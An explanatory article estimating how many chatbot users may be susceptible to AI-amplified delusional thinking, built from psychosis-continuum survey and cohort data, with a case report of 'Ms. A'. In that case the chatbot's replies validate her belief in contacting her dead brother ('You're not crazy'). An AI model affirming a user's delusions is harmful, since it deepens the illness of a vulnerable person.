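# How many chatbot users could be susceptible to AI-amplified delusional thinking: estimates from psychosis continuum data

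## Psychosis, the continuum model and what an estimate must count

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses some contact with reality, and its best-known signs are delusions and hallucinations. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions formed or grew stronger during long conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is hard to estimate how many users could be susceptible, because the reports don't include a count of the heavy users who came to no harm. Estimates therefore rely on older research into mild psychotic experiences in people who are not ill.

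*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described one of the first such cases in the psychiatric literature. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis, took an antidepressant and, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the stimulant methylphenidate. Very short of sleep after being on call, she began using ChatGPT, partly for mundane tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. Its replies included a warning that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was not possible, but also a long list of his traces online and the statement that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced,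 one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. She lost these beliefs on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in touch with her brother and spent three more days in hospital.

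### The basic terms

Ms. A's belief about her brother was a delusion, a false belief that a person holds with great conviction against the evidence and that their culture does not share. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar definitions from the two main diagnostic manuals. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, describes delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that they are not culturally normative. A hallucination, by contrast, is a perception, such as a voice, with no external cause. Ms. A's doctors mention no hallucinations.

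The definition of delusion is imprecise. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that a delusion can lack any one of the textbook features (certainty, resistance to argument, impossibility), and that these features don't cleanly separate delusions from superstition, religious experience or conspiracy thinking. Anyone who counts delusions by their odd content, whether with a questionnaire or with software that analyzes conversations, will therefore include many beliefs that no psychiatrist would treat.

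A psychotic experience resembles a hallucination or delusion, but the person who has it need not be ill. Examples include hearing a voice once in an empty room or briefly sensing that a television programme contains a private message. Staines, Healy and colleagues (2022), in *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review*, found that these experiences pass for about four in five people who have them. Ms. A described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking", which may be related to these experiences but milder, though her doctors do not report measuring it.

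A psychotic disorder is a diagnosed illness, such as schizophrenia, in which delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought impair the person's life. Psychosis, as the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) describes it in *Understanding Psychosis*, is a collection of symptoms that several illnesses can produce, and a person can have it without ever being diagnosed with schizophrenia or any other disorder. Sleep deprivation and certain prescription medicines can also cause it, and Ms. A had gone without sleep while taking a stimulant. The hospital discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder. Pierre and colleagues thought her case would fit either a brief psychotic disorder or mania to which lack of sleep had contributed.

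Her first admission was also her first episode of psychosis, meaning the first time a person shows signs of losing contact with reality. According to NAMI, a US mental health organisation, calling an episode "first" does not mean that more will follow.

Clinical high risk is the state psychiatrists look for before a first episode of psychosis. *Predictors of transition in patients with clinical high risk for psychosis*, an umbrella review, lists the three usual ways to qualify: weakened psychotic symptoms, full symptoms that are brief and go away by themselves, or a genetic risk together with a decline in functioning. A person with weakened symptoms can still wonder whether they are signs of a disorder. The brief symptoms last less than seven days, according to *Bridging the phenomenological gap between predictive basic-symptoms and attenuated positive symptoms*. Interviewers assess these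 criteria with structured schedules. Most people who meet them never develop a psychotic disorder, and Vasiliu, Marinescu and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis*, treat the category as a state of risk with several possible outcomes. DSM-5-TR lists the related "attenuated psychosis syndrome" among conditions that need further study.

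There is no report that Ms. A was interviewed for clinical high risk before her delusions began, and it is unclear whether she would have met the criteria. Her recorded family history was of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and her delusions cleared with medication rather than on their own.

### Degrees of belief

Two people can hold the same odd belief in very different ways. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* quotes Peters's summary of this point, "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". Psychologists usually separate conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much of the day the belief takes up) and distress. The Peters Delusions Inventory, a common questionnaire, lists 21 delusion-like beliefs and asks people to rate each one they say yes to on all three dimensions.

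A Hong Kong study shows why the distinction matters for counting. In *Dimensions of Delusions and Attribution Biases along the Continuum of Psychosis*, Tang and Leung (2015) gave the inventory to 70 patients with a first episode and 654 people from the community, 12 of whom scored above a cut-off for psychotic experiences on another questionnaire. Those 12 endorsed about 15 of the 21 beliefs on average, while the patients endorsed only 7. But the patients were much surer of their beliefs. Average conviction was 3.0 among patients, 1.6 among the 12 and 0.8 among everyone else, and preoccupation and distress followed the same order. A group of 12 is very small. The lowest averages also look partly like an artefact, because the inventory's ratings normally start at 1 and a lower mean suggests that people who endorsed nothing were counted as zero. That problem does not affect the contrast between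 the patients and the 12, which shows that a tally of odd beliefs can rank people in the wrong order. It also means that a chatbot could make someone worse without adding a new belief, by making an existing one firmer or more preoccupying.

The continuum model holds that mild psychotic experiences and psychotic disorder differ in degree, with no natural gap between them, though researchers still dispute this. *Functioning, symptom expression and risk along the psychosis continuum* (Butter, Shevlin and colleagues, 2023) divides the range into four groups: people with no psychotic experiences, people whose experiences do not distress them, people whose experiences do, and people with a diagnosis. Researchers usually divide the continuum by "need for care". If the model is right, the people chatbots might affect include many who have never seen a psychiatrist, and surveys of the general population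 can help count them.

### The name "AI psychosis"

Newspapers call cases like Ms. A's "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that it does not correspond directly to any existing one. Published accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

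Nielsen and Osler would drop "AI psychosis" as a diagnostic category. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment, and they see no more reason to build a disorder around AI than around neighbours. They also doubt that much about it is new, since an account from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who had delusional ideas about the influence of a mechanical "air loom". They object to a 2025 definition by Au Yeung and colleagues, which covered the onset or worsening of any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, an anxious person who worries more and sleeps worse after a week of chatting with an AI has AI psychosis.

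By August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues had moved closer to their critics' position. They now write "AI-associated psychosis" because the popular label implies a cause that nobody has established, and they accept that existing diagnoses may already cover many of the cases. They still think recognising the phenomenon would have practical benefits: doctors would ask new patients about chatbots, researchers would agree on what a case is, and regulators could log harms as they log the side effects of drugs. Nielsen and Osler partly agree, because a provocative term puts pressure on companies. These are reasons to draw attention to the problem, but they don't help anyone decide whom to count. Estimates can vary widely because the label covers anxiety, mania, romantic attachment and schizophrenia.

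John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, has proposed with two co-authors to classify cases by the part the chatbot played. He described four roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). The chatbot is a catalyst if symptoms begin in someone with no history of psychosis, an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms, a co-author if it helps develop a story that leads to risky action, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot. Torous considers the catalyst role very rare, and the wave of patients he expected from news reports never came. His observation is evidence about people ill enough to reach a clinic, but much weaker evidence about people whose beliefs have hardened while they carry on with their lives.

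"Amplified delusional thinking" here means an increase in the conviction, preoccupation, distress or reach of a delusional belief that is due to chatbot use. The term is narrower than psychosis because it leaves out hallucinations and disorganised speech. It is also wider, because it includes people with delusion-like beliefs who are not ill and may never be, as well as people with a long-standing disorder whose delusions get worse, whom a count of new cases would miss. It is also wider than "AI-associated delusions", a phrase that *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses only for persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together over sustained use.

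### Five nested groups

Reports about chatbots and delusions often give a number for one group of people and draw a conclusion about another. Five groups need separating, each lying inside the one before it:

1. Exposed users: everyone who uses a chatbot in the stated period, whatever their vulnerability.
2. Susceptible users: exposed users whose delusional thinking a chatbot could plausibly strengthen.
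3. Users who discuss delusional ideas with a chatbot, in earnest and about their own lives.
4. Users whose beliefs grow stronger because of those conversations.
5. Users who become ill because of it.

The words "in earnest" matter because a novelist who drafts a paranoid monologue with ChatGPT produces much the same text as a frightened person, and software that scans conversations may flag both. Even a correct flag shows only that someone voiced a delusional idea. It doesn't show whether the belief was weaker a month earlier or whether the chatbot contributed to any change. Hospital records identify people who are certainly ill, but they usually don't establish the cause. A survey of psychotic experiences in the general population can, at most, indicate susceptibility.

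Becoming ill *because of* a chatbot is the hardest condition to establish, since it requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Torous imagined a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. This person discusses delusional ideas with a chatbot and becomes ill, but should not be counted among those it made ill, because the schizophrenia would probably have developed anyway. Torous's other example is a patient with a well-managed illness who stays awake all night because of a fake romance with a chatbot. If the lost sleep makes the illness worse, chatbot use is the cause, even if no reply ever endorsed a delusion.

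Ms. A almost certainly belongs in the first three groups. She probably also belongs among those whose beliefs grew stronger, since Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion to form. It is less certain whether the chatbot made her ill, because she had slept very little and was taking a stimulant. Her second episode also arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then was running a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Her case alone cannot show how she would have fared under the same conditions without a chatbot. A collection of such cases cannot give a rate either, because, as Augustin and colleagues observe, the number of intensive users who stay well is unknown.

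### Measures of frequency and risk

The studies that bear on these groups report their results in a handful of standard measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime prevalence | The share of people who have ever had the condition | A woman of 40 who heard a voice once, at 19, counts |
| Past-year prevalence | The share who have had it in the last twelve months | The same woman does not count |
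| Incidence | The number of new cases in a population over a stated time | Between 15 and 100 of every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year (NIMH) |
| Relative risk | The risk in one group divided by the risk in another | Adolescents with psychotic experiences have about four times other adolescents' risk of a psychotic disorder (Staines and colleagues) |
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the condition whom a test flags | A questionnaire flagged 73.8% of those who had psychotic experiences according to an interview |
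| Specificity | The share of people without the condition whom the test clears | It cleared 77.1% of those who had none |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who really have the condition | Of those it flagged, 26.8% had psychotic experiences |

Lifetime prevalence can mislead here because it includes people whose only psychotic experience came decades before chatbots existed. Relative risk needs to be reported with the baseline risk, because four times a very small risk is still small.

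The last three examples come from one study, which Staines and colleagues cite, and their percentages are all consistent with a sample in which about 102 of every 1,000 people had psychotic experiences. The questionnaire would flag 75 of those 102 people and 206 of the 898 who had no such experiences, so only 75 of the 281 people flagged, a little over a quarter, would have had them. If the experiences were ten times rarer, only roughly 3% of the people flagged by the same questionnaire would have had them.

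## Population surveys: how many people report psychotic experiences

The most detailed international figures on psychotic experiences come from the World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys. In *Psychotic Experiences in the General Population*, McGrath, Saha and colleagues (2015) analyzed survey data from 31,261 adults in 18 countries. Interviewers visited these adults at home between 2001 and 2009, long before ChatGPT, so the answers show how common the experiences were without chatbots.

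Trained interviewers who were not clinicians read out questions from a fixed script, the Composite International Diagnostic Interview, about six kinds of experience. Two were hallucinations: seeing things and hearing voices that other people said did not exist. The other four were delusional experiences: that someone was putting thoughts into respondents' heads or taking thoughts out, that an outside force controlled their minds, that unrelated events or messages referred to them personally (psychiatrists call these "ideas of reference"), and that people were plotting to harm or follow them. An experience counted only if respondents said it had happened at least once when they were not dreaming, half asleep, drunk or on drugs.

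Over their lifetimes, 5.8% of respondents reported at least one of the six experiences, and 2.0% reported one in the past year. Hallucinations were more common (5.2%) than delusional experiences (1.3%), and about half of the people with a delusional experience had also hallucinated. Of those who reported any experience, 32.2% had one episode, 31.8% had two to five, and 6.0% had more than a hundred.

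McGrath and colleagues were studying people who were not ill, so they left out 140 people (0.4% of respondents) who had taken antipsychotics for their experiences or whose doctors had attributed those experiences to schizophrenia, psychosis or mania. People with a diagnosed illness also use chatbots, and their delusions can get worse too. If nearly all of the 140 had had delusional experiences, including them would raise the 1.3% to about 1.7%.

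### Reviews and other large surveys

*An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence* (Linscott and van Os, 2012) collected results from 61 groups of children and adults and reported a 7.2% prevalence of psychotic experiences. McGrath and colleagues describe this figure as a median. An earlier review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the psychosis continuum* (van Os, Linscott and colleagues), put the median at around 5%.

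Newer reviews have not changed these estimates much. Rockenschaub, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Unravelling Distress in Psychotic-Like Experiences*, put the figure at about 8%, but they take it from older work, including Linscott and van Os. *Incidence and persistence of psychotic experiences in the general population*, a meta-analysis of studies published up to January 2023, pools rates of onset and persistence rather than the proportion of people who have had psychotic experiences.

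Two other large surveys produced much higher figures. One was the World Health Survey, which covered 256,445 people in 52 countries. Nuevo, Chatterji and colleagues analysed it in *The continuum of psychotic symptoms in the general population* and found that 4.8% of people reported delusions of control and 8.4% reported delusions of reference or persecution. In the World Mental Health Surveys, only 0.3% reported mind control, 0.4% ideas of reference and 0.7% a plot against them. McGrath and colleagues point out that one likely reason for the difference is that the World Health Survey's questions about delusions did not exclude experiences that came from alcohol, drugs or sleep.

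The second survey, *Health Conditions and Psychotic Experiences* (Oh, Smith and Koyanagi, 2021), found that 448 of 2,554 adults in a national American panel, or 17.5%, had had a psychotic experience at some time, compared with 8.6% of the Americans in McGrath and colleagues' study. Oh and colleagues used a shortened version of the same interview, with four questions instead of six. One question asked whether respondents had ever sensed that something inexplicable was happening that others would struggle to believe, and a person once struck by an odd coincidence could say yes. Only the question about visions and voices excluded experiences related to sleep, alcohol or drugs, and the survey did not exclude people diagnosed with schizophrenia. Psychotic experiences may also have become more common in the seventeen years between the two American surveys, but the change of questions makes it impossible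 to tell.

### A survey of Canadian doctors

Even within one study, the share of people who report psychotic experiences can depend almost entirely on the threshold used. In *Psychotic-like experiences and associated factors in resident physicians*, Paquin, Guay and colleagues (2024) surveyed 502 doctors in specialist training in Québec in autumn 2022. The doctors completed the 15-item Community Assessment of Psychic Experiences (CAPE) online, answering about the previous three months. Of these doctors, 56.7% reported at least one experience on the questionnaire, but only 1.3% reached the cut-off that researchers use to screen for psychotic disorder.

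The scoring explains most of the gap. Each answer scores between 1 point ("never") and 4 points ("nearly always"), and the cut-off is an average of 1.75. A doctor who answers "sometimes" to one item and "never" to the rest averages 1.07 but is still counted in the 56.7%. To reach the cut-off, the same doctor would need 27 points, compared with the minimum of 15, which would take answering "sometimes" to twelve of the fifteen items or "nearly always" to four.

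The items also vary greatly in how strange they are. Of the doctors, 32.1% had felt that some people are not what they seem, and 31.9% that people were dropping hints or saying things with a double meaning. Only 3.6% had felt that there was a conspiracy against them, and 1.0% had heard voices when alone. Nearly all of the 56.7% endorsed at least one item about persecution (54.7% of all the doctors).

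Some of these suspicions were probably correct. Paquin and colleagues cite a survey in which 78.2% of Canadian resident physicians reported harassment or intimidation in the past year. Doctors from racialised minorities scored higher on the persecution items but not significantly higher on the others, which suggests that the questionnaire was partly measuring discrimination. In 2022, 3.0% of the doctors also answered yes to an item on whether electrical devices such as computers can influence the way they think. Someone who now consults a chatbot every day could answer yes without being deluded.

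The 1.3% figure is uncertain. Other researchers proposed the cut-off for a 20-item version of the questionnaire, and only six or seven of about 500 doctors passed it, so the margin of error runs from 0.5% to 4.0%. Doctors are also an unusual group. Paquin and colleagues compare them with 425 young adults from Québec, mostly women, with a median age of 22. Of these, 81.3% endorsed at least one item and 10.4% passed the cut-off. The doctors may have had fewer experiences, because people prone to psychosis are less likely to get through medical school, or the doctors may have been less willing to admit them.

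### Other reasons the figures differ

Interviews usually give lower figures than questionnaires because an interviewer can ask what actually happened. Moriyama, van Os and colleagues (2019), in *Differences Between Self-Reported Psychotic Experiences, Clinically Relevant Psychotic Experiences*, tested this with 2,241 Brazilian children aged 6 to 14. Psychologists read the children a 20-item version of the CAPE, asked for details and examples of each experience they reported, and discounted those explained by imagination, half-sleep or ordinary fear. About half of the children reported at least one experience, but 33% of the sample reported experiences and had none confirmed. The psychologists judged that 11% had clinically relevant experiences and a further 6% had symptoms strong enough to meet a threshold used for clinical high risk.

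These percentages would not hold for adult chatbot users. The sample contained many children with mental illness in the family, which raises the figures, and children probably report more fantasies than adults. But the direction of the effect fits the wider literature. Linscott and van Os found that the method of assessment explained a significant part of the variation between studies, and Staines and colleagues report its share as 19.7%. About four fifths of the variation therefore has other causes, including the choice of questions. Staines and colleagues cite a review that found 41 different assessment tools in 76 studies.

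The period a survey asks about also affects the result. McGrath and colleagues' figure was 5.8% for lifetime experiences but 2.0% for the past year. A short period doesn't guarantee a low figure, however, since the Canadian doctors' high figure covered only three months. Lifetime figures can be too low because people forget, or prefer not to mention, things that happened decades ago.

Requiring distress would lower the figures further. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, most psychotic experiences do not distress the person. McGrath and colleagues reported how often experiences occurred but not how upsetting they were, so their 1.3% includes people who were merely puzzled. Requiring distress is also questionable for chatbot users, because a person who is delighted to have received a secret message has no reason to seek help and will probably want to keep talking about it.

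### Clinical high risk

A stricter measure counts only people who meet the interview criteria for clinical high risk. Salazar de Pablo, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population*, pooled 13 samples with 26,835 people and found that 1.7% met these criteria, with a margin of error from 1.0% to 2.9%. Among people in clinical settings, mainly mental health services, the figure was 19.2%.

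The 1.7% estimate applies only to young people. The average age in the samples ranged from 13.9 to 24.0, and the share could be different among 50-year-olds. The estimate may also be slightly low. In nine of the 13 samples, researchers interviewed only the people who scored high on a questionnaire, so they would have missed anyone who scored low but would have qualified in an interview. The estimate was 1.5% in those samples and 2.7% in the samples where researchers interviewed everyone, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

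In a Swiss study, *Prevalence and Predictors of Interview-Assessed Clinical High-Risk Symptoms in the General Population* (Schultze-Lutter and Michel, 2018), trained psychologists interviewed 2,683 people aged 16 to 40 by telephone. They found that 13.8% had current symptoms that can indicate risk of psychosis. This is more than twice McGrath and colleagues' lifetime figure, so skilled interviewers do not always find fewer experiences than lay ones. The figure is higher partly because the psychologists also asked about "basic symptoms", subtle disturbances of thought and perception that people notice in themselves, and almost 10% had at least one. Most people with symptoms had them too rarely to qualify, and only 2.4% of participants met any criterion for clinical high risk. According to *Prevalence and clinical relevance of interview-assessed psychosis-risk symptoms*, the share fell to 1.1%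 under the narrower criteria that the European Psychiatric Association recommends.

Clinical high risk is a poor definition of who is susceptible to AI-amplified delusional thinking, though it is useful for counting people who may already need care. A person can meet the criteria with hallucinations or basic symptoms but no delusional ideas. The criteria also exclude people who already have a psychotic disorder and people who have held an odd belief for years without getting worse.

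### Delusional experiences compared with all psychotic experiences

Of the 5.8% of respondents who reported a psychotic experience, nearly four in five (4.5% of all respondents) had only hallucinated. The other 1.3% reported a delusional experience. The most common experience was a visual hallucination, which 3.8% of respondents reported. Amplification means an increase in a delusional belief, and a man who once saw a figure at the end of his bed and thought no more about it has no such belief for a chatbot to strengthen. The 1.3% is therefore a better starting point than the 5.8%.

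Some people who report hallucinations arguably belong in the estimate. Someone who hears a voice may well ask a chatbot where it comes from, and if the chatbot treats a supernatural explanation as plausible, the hallucination could turn into a delusion. Nobody knows how many people with hallucinations are at risk of this, so the 5.8% is best treated as a high estimate.

The 1.3% is a lifetime figure, and McGrath and colleagues give no past-year figure for delusional experiences alone. If the ratio of past-year to lifetime cases were the same as for all psychotic experiences (2.0% to 5.8%), about 0.45% of adults would have had a delusional experience in the past year. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because delusional experiences recur more often than hallucinations. In the 12 countries with frequency data by type, 12.5% of people with a delusional experience reported more than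 a hundred episodes, compared with 6.6% of those with hallucinations. Among people with ideas of reference, the share was 23.1%.

The 1.3% could also be too low because four questions cannot cover every delusion. None covers contact with the dead or grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission. Ms. A's conviction that she could communicate with her brother would not clearly have counted under any of the four, though her belief that ChatGPT was testing her might have. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have missed culture-specific beliefs. Pappa (2025) makes the same criticism of the field in general, noting that almost all established scales come from Western countries and that their developers may have left out the themes that vary most between cultures.

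### Age and country

Psychotic experiences become less common with age. Staines and colleagues give a prevalence of about 17% in children, 8% in adolescents, 5–7% in adults and 3% in people aged 70 or over. The decline during adulthood may be mainly in delusional experiences. McGrath and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 29 were significantly more likely to report delusional experiences than those over 60, while hallucinations were unrelated to age.

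Chatbot users are younger than the general population, so the 1.3% figure probably understates the share among them. It also excludes teenagers, because McGrath and colleagues studied only adults. Including teenagers would raise the figure by an uncertain amount, because many of the psychotic experiences that young people report are ruled out when a psychologist asks for details.

Differences between countries are larger. The lifetime prevalence of any psychotic experience ranged from 1.0% in Romania to 14.9% in São Paulo, the only part of Brazil in the study. For delusional experiences, the range was from 0.1% in Romania to 5.7% in Belgium. Some of this variation is noise from small numbers, since the Belgian figure rests on 20 people out of 319 and the American figure of 1.3% on 41 out of 2,304. Some may also reflect differences in how willing people are to tell an interviewer in their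 home that they hear voices.

Rich countries are over-represented, with nine of the 18 countries and 47% of the respondents, although most of the world's people live elsewhere. India was not in the study, Nigeria was the only country from sub-Saharan Africa, and the Chinese respondents all lived in Shenzhen. However, rates of delusional experiences differ only moderately with national income, from 0.9% in the poorest group of countries to 1.7% in the middle group and 1.4% in the richest. If these averages also hold for the countries that were left out, the estimate would stay between 0.9% and 1.7% wherever the users lived, and changing the questionnaire can move it much further than that.

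### Candidate definitions of "susceptible"

The narrowest definition would include only people with a psychotic disorder, about 0.4% of the population according to the median of 73 studies that Salazar de Pablo and colleagues cite. This is too narrow because it would exclude Ms. A before her first admission. Counting everyone who says yes to one item on a long questionnaire would include too many people to be useful, and much of what they report is ordinary or justified suspicion.

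The most reasonable central definition of susceptibility is having had a delusional experience at any point in life. This applies to 1.3% of people, or 1.7% if we include those whom McGrath and colleagues excluded as probably ill. The figure for clinical high risk is also 1.7%, but this is a coincidence, since the two figures describe different people. A stricter definition would count only delusional experiences in the past year, and a looser one would count any lifetime psychotic experience.

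No survey has measured susceptibility to AI-amplified delusional thinking, so all of these definitions are substitutes. Cullen, Labad and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability* that mild experiences are not a clinically valid proxy for psychotic symptoms or disorders. Many people who once thought a neighbour was plotting against them would not be swayed by a chatbot. Others who would have answered no to every survey question could still develop a delusion after several nights without sleep. The groups in the table overlap, so their percentages cannot be added.

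| Definition of "susceptible" | Percentage | Source and population |
|---|---|---|
| Has a psychotic disorder | 0.4% | Median of 73 studies, cited by Salazar de Pablo and colleagues |
| Delusional experience in the past year | About 0.45% | Inferred from McGrath and colleagues, adults in 18 countries |
| Delusional experience ever | 1.3% | McGrath and colleagues |
| The same, with people excluded as probably ill | About 1.7% | Inferred from McGrath and colleagues |
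| Meets criteria for clinical high risk | 1.7% | Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, adolescents and young adults |
| Any psychotic experience in the past year | 2.0% | McGrath and colleagues |
| Any psychotic experience ever | 5.8% | McGrath and colleagues |
| Any psychotic experience, median of many studies | 7.2% | Linscott and van Os, children and adults |
| Delusions of reference or persecution, with sleep and drugs not excluded | 8.4% | Nuevo and colleagues, 52 countries |
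| Reaches the CAPE screening cut-off | 1.3% of resident physicians, 10.4% of young adults | Paquin and colleagues, Québec |
| Any psychotic experience ever, on four broad questions | 17.5% | Oh and colleagues, US adults |
| Endorses at least one CAPE item | 56.7% of resident physicians, 81.3% of young adults | Paquin and colleagues, Québec |

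## Follow-up studies: how often mild experiences become illness

Most people who report psychotic experiences never develop a psychotic disorder. To learn how many do, researchers question a group of people, called a cohort, and contact them again years later. They call developing a first psychotic disorder "transition".

Linscott and van Os's review, the source of the 7.2% prevalence, also includes results from such follow-ups. Among people who reported psychotic experiences, the experiences went away in about 80% and persisted in about 20%, and 7.4% developed a psychotic disorder. Many of those who developed a disorder probably had persistent experiences, since Staines and colleagues cite an eight-year study in which people with repeated experiences had a higher risk of illness than people whose experiences passed. But even if all of them did, only 37% of people with persistent experiences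 developed a disorder, while the rest continued to have experiences without one.

Staines and colleagues prefer "recurring" to "persistent", which can suggest something constant, because even people with repeated experiences go for long periods without any. Nobody can yet predict reliably whose experiences will come back. Staines and colleagues describe one statistical model that correctly identified 68.8% of the people with recurring experiences but also wrongly flagged 45.6% of those whose experiences were transient. A simple split into fading and persisting may be too coarse. Hudson, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied 4,448 young people in England in *The longitudinal association between adverse childhood experiences and persistence of psychotic-like experiences* and found that three typical courses between the ages of 12 and 24 fitted the data best.

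### The yearly risk

The 7.4% figure is hard to use because it covers no stated period, and more people will fall ill in twenty years than in three. *Do subthreshold psychotic experiences predict clinical outcomes* (Kaymaz, Drukker and colleagues, 2012) gives a yearly risk instead, based on six general-population cohorts followed for between 3 and 24 years. Among people who had reported psychotic experiences at the start, 0.56% a year went on to a "clinical psychotic outcome", 3.5 times the yearly rate of 0.16% among everyone else.

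If these rates stayed constant, 5.5% of people with psychotic experiences and 1.6% of people without them would become ill within ten years. Reaching Linscott and van Os's 7.4% at 0.56% a year would take nearly 14 years, which is plausible given the length of the follow-ups. The two reviews therefore roughly agree, but they are not independent, because Jim van Os worked on both and they probably share some cohorts.

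The 0.56% is an average over people with very different risks. Kaymaz and colleagues found that the risk rose with the severity and persistence of the experiences, so it should be well below 0.56% for someone who heard a voice once at 19 and well above it for someone who has suspected a plot for years. Cullen and colleagues consider the risk in children and adolescents with psychotic experiences, though raised, too low for preventive treatment to be feasible.

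### The Avon birth cohort

Hudson and colleagues studied young people from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, one of the most detailed sources on how psychotic experiences develop. The study recruited pregnant women in Avon, in the west of England, who were due to give birth between April 1991 and December 1992. Researchers later interviewed the children at several ages and judged which of their answers counted as psychotic experiences.

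Zammit and colleagues (2013) found that 433 of the 4,724 participants interviewed at 18 (9.2%) had suspected or definite psychotic experiences. Sullivan, Kounali and colleagues (2020), in *A population-based cohort study examining the incidence and impact of psychotic experiences*, followed the cohort to 24 and found that new psychotic experiences were most frequent in late adolescence. They also tested whether an "at-risk mental state" at 18, essentially an older name for clinical high risk, predicted a psychotic disorder by 24.

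The positive predictive value was 21.1% and the sensitivity only 14.3%. These percentages and their margins of error match 4 out of 19 and 4 out of 28, which implies that four of the 19 participants in the at-risk state at 18 became ill, as did 24 others who had not been in it. With so few people, the true predictive value could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

The result was very different when Sullivan and colleagues counted every psychotic experience that children reported, whether or not the interviewer agreed that it was psychotic. By this looser measure, about 60% of those with a psychotic disorder at 24 had reported one at 12 (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2020). That doesn't make self-reports a good predictor of illness, because many children report such experiences, as in Moriyama and colleagues' Brazilian sample.

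The cohort has also lost many members. The 4,724 interviewed at 18 were about a third of the nearly 14,000 children who were alive at age one. If young people who are becoming ill are less likely to turn up for an interview, the study will have missed some cases.

### Why patients at clinical high risk have much higher rates

Articles on psychosis risk often quote transition rates for people at clinical high risk, which are far higher than those for people in the general population with psychotic experiences. Cullen and colleagues give 20% after two years and 35% after ten for the high-risk group, while Kaymaz and colleagues' rate implies about 1.1% and 5.5% for the general-population group. The relative difference is greatest at the beginning because the high-risk group's transitions are concentrated there. Cullen and colleagues' figures work out at nearly 11% a year for the first two years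 and under 3% a year for the next eight.

The patients in these studies had usually come to a specialised clinic for help because they, a relative or a doctor was worried, and a trained interviewer had then confirmed that they met the criteria. Few people with psychotic experiences seek help. In the data that Zammit and colleagues published alongside their paper, 47 of 367 participants with suspected or definite experiences (13%) had sought help, as had 41 of the 195 with definite experiences (21%).

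The patients' rate is too high to apply to the public. If 20% of the 7.2% of people with psychotic experiences became ill within two years, that would be 1.4% of the whole population. Cullen and colleagues estimate that only around 1% of people develop a psychotic disorder over their entire lives.

How participants were recruited can predict later illness better than their symptoms do. *Do psychotic symptoms predict future psychotic disorders in adolescent psychiatry inpatients?* followed teenagers for 17 years after they were admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Of those with mild psychotic symptoms on admission, 24% were later diagnosed with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, compared with 20% of those with no psychotic symptoms, a difference that was not statistically significant. Psychiatric admission at that age was already a strong warning sign, even without psychotic symptoms.

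Rates are not always high among people seen by mental health services, though. *A Population-Based Longitudinal Study of Symptoms and Signs* followed Israelis aged 18 to 21 for up to nine years after they were examined at military outpatient clinics. Depending on the symptom, only 0.54% to 1.99% of those who had it were later hospitalized with a schizophrenia-type psychotic disorder. Most patients at these ordinary clinics presumably came about something other than psychosis, and the study counted only people who were admitted to hospital.

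In the Avon sample, whose members were not chosen for seeking help, 21.1% of 19 people became ill within six years. That is too few people to show whether the patients' rates apply outside clinics. The result also covers only people who met the strict interview criteria. Nobody has found a rate near 20% among the much larger group who say yes to a survey question about voices or plots.

### How many new cases come from people with psychotic experiences

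The calculation below applies Kaymaz and colleagues' rates and the 7.2% prevalence to 100,000 people to estimate how many of those who become ill had already reported psychotic experiences.

| Group | People | Yearly risk | New cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported psychotic experiences | 7,200 | 0.56% | 40.3 |
| Reported none | 92,800 | 0.16% | 148.5 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.19% | 188.8 |

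About 21% of new cases (40.3 of 188.8) come from people with psychotic experiences. The other 79% come from people without them, who have a lower individual risk but are thirteen times as numerous. A safeguard that covered only people who had reported psychotic experiences would miss that 79%.

Only part of the 21% reflects extra risk. If people with psychotic experiences had the same 0.16% risk as everyone else, 11.5 of their 40.3 cases would still occur. The excess is the other 28.8 cases, or about 15% of all cases. Cullen and colleagues give a comparable figure of about 10% for people at clinical high risk.

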